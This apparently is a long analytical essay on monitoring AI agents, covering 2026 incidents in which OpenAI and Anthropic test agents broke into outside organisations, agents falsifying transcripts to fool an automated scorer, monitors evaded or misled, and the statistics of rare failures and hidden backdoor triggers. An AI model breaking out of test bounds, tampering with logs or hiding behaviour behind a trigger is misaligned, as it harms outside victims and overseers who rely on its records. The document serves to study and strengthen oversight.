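An alarm about its own systems led OpenAI to the answer. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The tool had detected the activity, and most of this damage came from the delay in responding.

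On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running that day, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack.

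### Coverage figures and what they count

OpenAI was closely monitoring other agents at the time, including the coding agents its own staff use, and had published figures from that monitoring in March 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had run for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them while staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation had reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

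This system reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so a company that sees only the outputs of a hosted model shouldn't expect the same performance. OpenAI found that the system had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it covers only cases obvious enough for an employee to notice.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper on giving outside evaluators employee-level access, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's report that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. However, they add that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the Hugging Face attack began.

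Both statements can be true, because OpenAI had focused this monitoring on internal coding and given less attention to research work such as model tests. A figure of 99.9% covers only the traffic that someone decided to count. The uncounted traffic may also be the most dangerous, as it was here, because OpenAI was running unusually persistent agents on hacking tasks with the normal filters off.

OpenAI had kept transcripts of the attack, including reasoning in which agents discussed what they were doing. Investigators read the transcripts weeks later, but no reasoning monitor had checked them as they arrived, so the monitors best placed to detect the agents' plans failed for lack of coverage.

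In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found the system did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed all subagent calls. A subagent is a helper that an agent starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

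The same fault would be serious in the purchasing agent's monitoring. If the agent passed each invoice to a subagent and the monitor received only the main agent's messages, the log might contain every conversation but none of the payments. The company could easily miss this because the log would look normal. METR was working inside Anthropic when it found the gaps there, and it called another flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

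The investigation at OpenAI included a coverage test that other companies could copy. Wijk and colleagues had two records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

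A test like this can't find activity that left no trace in either record. For example, the agents sometimes communicated through other services, and a sample drawn from the board would miss those exchanges. Wijk and colleagues searched for them separately and judged them to be a small minority.

### How long developers took to find out

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed.

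| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin using a message board | 12 May 2026 | Around 26 May 2026 | An internal OpenAI team |
| OpenAI agents take over the package store | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | OpenAI staff, after an outage |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face first; OpenAI staff then found the connection |
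| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |

No live alarm alerted the developer to any of the break-ins at outside organisations. The victims did not reliably notice them either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed theirs. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

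The last row of the table exists because the first review was incomplete. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that it had used an automated search to choose which transcripts to examine, and the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. After finding the fourth case, the company widened the review to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

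An audit can therefore also miss incidents in transcripts it doesn't search. Anthropic's July count of three incidents was accurate for the transcripts it had searched, but too low for its cybersecurity tests as a whole. The wider review is much stronger evidence, though it still depends on the first scan recognising signs of internet access and on Claude correctly judging the conduct of other Claude models.

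### Would the usual guardrails have raised an alarm?

OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Its three pieces of evidence all come from its own tests, and most are preliminary.

In OpenAI's evaluations, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the high-risk answers that its models gave in ExploitGym. This is plausible, but ExploitGym asks for working attacks, so the filters ought to flag both an agent that follows the rules of the exercise and one that breaks into another company. If they flag both, staff can't use the alarms to tell when the test has gone wrong.

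OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside the exercise. With the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's commercial coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research instructions. That would be valuable prevention, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would notice the remaining attempts.

The most relevant evidence comes from auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company doesn't say how many transcripts it used or exactly what share of the dangerous actions would have been flagged.

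Blocking most harmful actions might be enough to stop a single agent, since one blocked action can end an attack. It is less reassuring when hundreds of agents share their discoveries. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them where the others could use them. A replay also keeps the agents' behaviour fixed, so it can't show how they would have responded to a block. These agents rarely gave up, and they might have tried something else.

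METR and Redwood did not test the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Wijk and colleagues do think the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's, namely that the filters would have hindered the actions.

Anthropic similarly wrote in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. It later tested several safeguards separately and found that the hacking filters from its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, while the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

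A new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. This would have been a failure of detection, because the monitor would have received the full activity and still not flagged it. Anyone who claims that "our safeguards would have caught it" should therefore say which safeguard they mean.

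Another weakness of replays is that the developer already knows what to look for. Planted violations are a better test, although the results depend on how hard the tester tries to evade the monitor. Charnock and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known examples of models cheating at their tasks. In METR's exercise, by contrast, simple attacks reliably fooled the monitors for internal agents, even when METR had warned them about the attack. The tests used different monitors, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who hears only the 90% figure should ask whether anyone was trying to evade the monitor.

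### When the record is false

Coverage, detection and response all depend on the log being accurate. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from agents at OpenAI and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, so that the recorded commands or results did not match the real ones. The researchers identified at least 96 such transcripts. Every case they found was an obvious, small-scale trial, and they saw no agent use the method to hide a large part of its work.

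According to their written reasoning, the agents tampered to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found no reasoning about tampering aimed at human readers. This is only partly comforting for a company that relies on logs, since a record falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead an investigator.

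The 7% is probably too low, because the investigators used language models to search the transcripts and later found tampering that the search had missed. They acknowledge that subtler falsification would be harder to detect. They doubt it was common, though, because they would have expected to find cases between the obvious trials and a perfect deception, and they found none.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that nobody altered the logs after they were written, in which case they could still contain results that were already false when they were recorded. Neither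 report resolves the discrepancy.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been resetting themselves, which erased recent history. Some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose, though the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that could have let them change old messages. Wijk and colleagues think material changes were unlikely but can't rule them out.

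A company should copy each log entry, as it is created, to a place where the agent has no permission to write, so that an agent that gains more power later can't change earlier entries. To find entries that were false from the start, the company still needs a second source, which for the purchasing agent would again be the bank.

### Stopping the agent in time

An alarm passes through several stages before anyone acts on it. A filter may discard it as unimportant, a language model may summarise it badly, or it may wait in a queue over a weekend. Developers have tested these stages less than the monitors. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, by its own account, has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review in its monitoring process. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real cases the new version discards.

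The useful measure is how long it takes to stop the agent after a harmful act, compared with how long the harm takes. The test runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who received an alarm within an hour could have cut most of them short. But Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour before the package registry's security systems removed it, and 15 systems had already run it. An hourly review would have been too slow to prevent those systems from running it.

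After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to alarms from its reasoning monitors, and it now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. Other consequences, including slower model development, are part of the company's wider decisions about deployment.

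The pause rule matters most because it stops the test unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless someone could show a need to stop it. If these limits had applied to the alert on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:00, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI also states that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it describes no test of this claim. Even if the claim is right, a page is useful only if the recipient makes a better decision than staff did in June, when they already knew about the message board. The new rule makes a better decision more likely, but an engineer could still dismiss strange behaviour in a hacking test as a false alarm.

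Some actions leave no time for a person to decide whether to stop them. A bank transfer may become impossible to recover within minutes, so the purchasing agent's owner shouldn't rely on an alarm for payments above $10,000. The payment system should hold each of these payments until it finds a matching authorisation. For slower harms, such as an unpaid invoice, a daily review by a named person would be enough. The owner can test the arrangement by planting a harmless violation on a Saturday night and noting when the agent stops.

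## Working out what alarms and silence show

Staff are more likely to stop the purchasing agent in time if they trust the monitor's alarms, and their trust will depend on how many earlier alarms were false. Suppose that 20 of the month's 200,000 sessions contain a violation. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 18 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,980 compliant sessions, and only about one alarm in 112 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, reviewers will spend about 336 hours a month, the equivalent of two full-time jobs, to find 18 violations.

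### Why most alarms are false

The problem comes from the low base rate, which is the share of sessions that contain a violation. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alarms that are real = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here b is 0.0001, so compliant sessions outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one. Even a small f therefore produces far more false alarms than there are violations. Judging an alarm only by the monitor's accuracy, and ignoring b, is the base-rate fallacy.

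Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects intrusions on computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Sensitivity, the share of intrusions caught, had a much smaller effect. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

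Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most people would distrust a system if half its alarms were false. For the purchasing agent, more than 99% of alarms are false. He also repeated old advice that intruders should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

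### Reducing false alarms

Many monitors give each session a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes some real ones. Suppose the company raises it until the false-alarm rate is 0.05% and the sensitivity is 60%. Reviewers now receive about 100 false alarms and 12 real ones, which they can check in under 19 hours, but the monitor misses eight violations instead of two. That may be acceptable if a violation costs a few hundred dollars, but not if one could empty the company's account.

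The company could instead raise the base rate by checking only the sessions where a violation could occur. If all 20 violations are unauthorised payments above $10,000, and only 1,000 sessions include a payment that large, the monitor can ignore the other 199,000. With its original settings, it would then raise about 10 false alarms and 18 real ones. This works only if the rule applies to a small share of sessions and the company can identify those sessions reliably.

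Another option is to have a second monitor check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 2,000 false alarms to 20 and still confirm 16 of the 18 real ones. But the two monitors' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for every program. Similarly, an email that reads "fine by me" could confuse both monitors if they are language models.

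*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts that acting on every alarm is too expensive and that ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. These policies suit only slower harms, such as an unpaid invoice.

The figures for sessions without alarms look much better, but they mostly reflect how rare violations are. With the original settings, 99.999% of those sessions are compliant, and the figure would still be 99.99% if the monitor were switched off. Axelsson saw "no cause for concern", and he was right for a security officer looking at a single event. But a safety claim covers the whole month, so it depends on how many violations the monitor missed.

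### What a clean month rules out

Suppose that reviewers check all of the month's alarms and find no violation. They will still have had alarms to check, because a monitor with even a 0.05% false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms in 200,000 sessions. If it raised none, the owner should check whether it was running.

Assume for the moment that the monitor and reviewers miss nothing. Let p be the chance that a session contains a violation, and assume that p is the same for every session and that the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

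(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The formula is called the rule of three. For a month of 200,000 sessions, it gives a limit of 3 in 200,000, so a clean month is compatible with an average of up to three violations a month.

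Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had caused no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and advise using it when there are more than 30 cases. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and after 200 clean pages the limit falls to 1.5%.

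However long the record is, a clean period leaves room for about three violations in the next period of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini express this as a prediction. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and it then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean month, an owner with no other evidence should expect only a 50% chance that the next month will be clean.

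Some statisticians consider the rule of three too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. If the purchasing agent has ten rules and a clean month on each, the correct limit for the total is still three violations a month, because the record for all ten rules together is also clean. Adding up the ten separate limits would give 30.

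The company should avoid that mistake, but using other information helps only if the information is good. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach but insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation. In one of their examples, someone wants a program with an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The test can support the conclusion that the program is that reliable only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

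### Correcting for missed violations

A real monitor misses some violations. If it catches each one with probability s, the chance that a session produces a confirmed violation is ps rather than p. Putting ps into the same calculation gives:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

At the higher threshold, s is 0.6, so a month without a confirmed violation is compatible with a rate of up to 3/(200,000 × 0.6), or five violations a month. The table shows the limit for other values of s.

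| Sensitivity | Highest average number of violations a month |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | No limit |

The value of s has to account for the reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly dismiss one in five real alarms, s falls from 60% to 48% and the limit rises to just over six. Only sessions that reached the monitor count towards n.

The bottom row of the table applies to every kind of failure the monitor cannot recognise, including harms that no rule covers, such as leaked bank details. An unknown sensitivity is no better, because the owner can't rule out that it is zero.

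A monitor's average sensitivity can hide types of violation that it never catches. A monitor with 60% sensitivity might catch 60% of every type, or it might catch 90% of the common types, which make up two-thirds of all violations, and none of the rest. In the second case, a month without alarms puts no upper limit on how many violations of the other types occurred.

The company can estimate s by planting violations in ordinary traffic, as it did to test detection. If it plants 100 unauthorised payments and the monitor flags 60, the true sensitivity for such payments is probably between 50% and 70%. A cautious owner would use 50%, which raises the limit to six violations a month. The rule of three applies to this test as well, so a monitor that caught all 30 planted violations might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones.

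But people can only plant failures they have thought of. Axelsson describes a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The testers simulated network traffic, modelled partly on that of a large air force base, and inserted various attacks. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks the detectors had not met before. These were network tools from before 2000. An AI monitor that understands ordinary language may cope better with unfamiliar cases, but someone would still have to measure that.

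False alarms did not become more common in the DARPA test, but Axelsson suspected that this was only because the harmless traffic had stayed the same. A company that measures its monitor's false-alarm rate on last month's invoices could get more false alarms than it expected when it starts buying from a new country.

To avoid relying on the monitor's sensitivity, people can examine a random sample of sessions, flagged or not. They can notice a leaked bank account number without a rule about it, but their review is expensive. If they examined 3,000 sessions thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on harmful sessions would be one in 1,000, or 200 a month. This limit is much higher than five a month, but it covers any harm that a careful reader would recognise.

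An honest monthly report would therefore give separate figures. The owner could say that unauthorised payments probably happen no more than five or six times a month, that other harms visible to a careful reader affect no more than 200 sessions, and that nobody has a figure for anything else.

### When sessions are alike or things change

The calculation treats the 200,000 sessions as 200,000 separate pieces of evidence. But suppose they come from 2,000 suppliers, each sending 100 almost identical invoices. If the agent handles all of a supplier's invoices the same way, the company has tested it on only 2,000 cases. The limit becomes 3/2,000, or 300 sessions a month. The correct limit is probably between the two, because language models vary their answers and even similar invoices differ a little.

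The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but a model update can change it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the agent's model changed on the 25th of a 30-day month, only about 33,000 sessions ran on the current version. At 60% sensitivity, the limit rises from five violations a month to 30.

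A company might reply that earlier updates caused no trouble. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar argument about software from a developer whose previous products all succeeded. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten harmless updates would therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next one causes trouble. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes the new update resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

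An agent's reliability depends on its users as much as on the model. Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and give the example of operating systems that are much more reliable at some sites than at others. A record built up with honest suppliers shows little about how the agent will treat fraudulent ones. Once a fraudster finds an email that works, they will send it again, so p can rise suddenly without any change to the agent. An extreme case is a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use.

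### Why very low rates are out of reach

For some systems, a single failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for passenger aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Littlewood and Strigini's weaker standard, a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, still requires a billion hours without a failure.

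In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about testing software "as a black box" in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure if the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. One copy would take more than a million years, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

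Running many copies is much easier for an AI company. People send language models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so a large provider could fairly quickly collect three billion queries without a recorded failure. But at a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce about one failure a day. The more people use a model, the lower its failure rate has to be to keep failures rare, so a large volume of data doesn't remove the problem.

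Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but take little time to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their standard would take 16 days. But someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but added that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the method for judging answers can be trusted completely. In the corrected formula, n is now easy to increase, and the main uncertainty is in s. If a monitor's sensitivity to a type of failure is zero, a billion sessions set no better limit than a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a numerical limit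 on what testing can show, since that limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

The rule of three counts each session only as a pass or a fail, so it uses very little of the available information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone sends the same request 10,000 times. They define a query's "elicitation probability" as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

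The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p for every test query. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, these scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Extending the line gives about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Some deployment queries would then be forecast to produce bad answers quite often, even though ordinary testing might not have produced a single one from the 1,000 test queries.

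Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

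A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is still useful when there is no other estimate. For safety, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers never forecast for deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking the answers would have cost too much. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for new users or against attackers who adapt. The method also depends on a labeller to recognise the bad behaviour. If the labeller misses every leak of bank details, the measured elicitation probability for that harm will be zero for every query, leaving nothing to forecast from.

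Later research supports the idea that clean tests can miss rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. But this method requires access to the model's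 internals, which the purchasing agent's owner doesn't have.

The researchers found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. But they could accurately predict the average and worst risk for untried requests by using measurements from a whole set of requests.

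In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without internal access to the model. They look for prompts that produce fairly long answers, then search near those prompts for ones that produce even longer answers, and so on. If one in ten of the prompts tried at each of four stages passes, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000, and the researchers can estimate it without waiting for an event that rare. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

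Length suits this method because it varies by degree. An unauthorised payment either happens or doesn't, so the company would need a way to measure how close the agent came to making one. The prompts were also strings of words generated by a mathematical procedure, not requests from real users, and the estimates changed substantially when the procedure changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as failure rates in actual use.

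Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during deployment as well as before it, to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. The purchasing agent's owner could sample each week's sessions, rerun each sampled session many times with the payment system disconnected, and record how often the agent tries to make an unauthorised payment. This is testing rather than pure monitoring, but it could reveal that a violation is becoming more likely before one appears in the log, and weekly sampling would reflect gradual changes in the model and the suppliers.

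## Recognising when an unsafe system would look the same

Suppose the monitor covers every session of the purchasing agent for a month, its labels are correct, and reviewers find no violation. The owner should still ask whether an unsafe agent would have produced the same trace. If so, the trace is no evidence that the agent is safe. Statistics on clean records don't settle the question, because an unsafe agent may be waiting for conditions that the records don't contain.

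### Two agents with the same record

In his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, which the experimenter never sees, and each input can move it to a different state. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

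An unsafe agent can behave exactly like a safe one for as long as it is monitored. For example, agent A might always ask for authorisation before paying more than $10,000, while agent B counts its sessions and stops asking after session 200,000. Monitoring the first 200,000 sessions can't distinguish them. Monitoring the next 200,000 would expose B, but not an agent C that stops asking after session 400,000.

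If two machines have at most n states each, start from known states and differ at all, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. For machines with three states and two possible inputs, an experimenter could try all 32 sequences of five inputs, restarting the machine each time. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine of this kind without a limit on the number of states, but a large part of them can still be identified.

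The agent has a limited number of states because its computer has finite memory, but the limit is far too large to help. Just 300 bits of memory allow 2^300 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

For any trace, some unsafe system would have produced the same one, so the owner has to ask which kinds would have. An agent that ignored the payment limit one time in a hundred would almost certainly have been caught within the month, but one that ignored it only when a rare trigger occurred might not have been.

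### A trigger that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly tests before release can misjudge a system with a trigger. The paper is a single-author preprint. It uses these symbols:

- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the highest chance that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest chance that an input in real use contains it.
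- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the average losses without and with the trigger, where a loss is a score for harm between 0 and 1.
- L is the gap between those losses, |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|.

The evaluator knows that the system is one of two. The safe one has an average loss of ℓ₀ in all conditions. The unsafe one gives the same outputs as the safe one until it meets a trigger, and its average loss in real use differs from the safe system's by at least δL. The evaluator runs m tests on inputs drawn at random from the test material, then estimates the average loss in real use. Whatever method the evaluator chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least:

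(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The first factor is a quarter of the gap in risk between the two systems, and the quarter comes from the method of proof. The second is the chance that none of the m tests contains a trigger, in which case both systems give identical results.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 but in 5% of real sessions, so ε is 0.00001 and δ is 0.05. Suppose also that it turns a harmless session into a completely harmful one, so L is 1. After 10,000 tests, the bound is:

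(0.05 × 1/4) × 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.0125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.011

The evaluator's estimate will therefore be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points on average for one of the systems. An evaluator who meets no trigger does best to guess a risk of about 2.4%, between the safe system's 0% and the unsafe system's 5%. The average error is then about 2.4 points for either system, about twice that minimum. If the purchasing agent had this trigger, the 5% would mean 10,000 harmful sessions a month.

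More tests would help, but many are needed when triggers are rare. If the probability ε that a test includes a trigger is 0.00001, an evaluator needs 100,000 tests on average to meet the first one. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of meeting at least one takes about 3/ε tests, or 300,000. With 10,000 tests, the chance is under 10%.

### What the proofs assume

The bound assumes that the unsafe system looks exactly like the safe one until it encounters a trigger. A real system might be detectable earlier, for example through odd wording or unusual delays. However, the bound also assumes, in the evaluator's favour, that an evaluator who encounters a trigger can always recognise the difference.

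It also assumes that the evaluator draws test inputs at random. Real testers search for weaknesses and adapt to what they find. Srivastava has a separate bound for them:

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is only about 0.000002. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so no search does better than chance. But the scattering also makes the trigger about as rare in real use as in tests, which leaves hardly any risk to misjudge. The bound therefore doesn't cover the dangerous case, in which a trigger is rare in tests and common in use.

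Srivastava covers that case with cryptography. In his construction, whoever supplies the real inputs holds a secret that lets them turn every input into a trigger. An evaluator without the secret can't find a trigger in a feasible amount of time, even by choosing inputs cleverly. However, the proof fails if the evaluator can run the calculation that the system uses to recognise triggers, for example after extracting it from the model's weights, because that calculation makes it easy to construct a trigger.

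Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for white-box evaluators. They use a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and guesses whether a trigger is present. Its quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0. To estimate the risk to within ε_R, with a chance of failure of at most η, the evaluator needs this many samples from real use and the same number from tests:

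18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

For a perfect probe, an accuracy of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 990,000 samples of each kind.

The comparison is unfair because only the white-box evaluator can sample real use. A black-box evaluator who had the same samples and could recognise harm could average the losses. By the inequality used in Srivastava's proof, about 18,500 real sessions would give the same accuracy and confidence. Only 59 would be needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger. The white-box theorem therefore supports sampling real use more than it supports looking inside the model.

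Another reason for caution about the white-box figure is that an evaluator has to know the probe's accuracy, which is hard to measure for a trigger nobody has found. The proof also treats the average loss on triggered inputs as if every test contributed to it, but at the example's trigger rate, only about ten of 990,000 tests would contain a trigger. The bound for random tests is more dependable because its proof is a short, standard argument that a reader can check.

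### A car that passed every test

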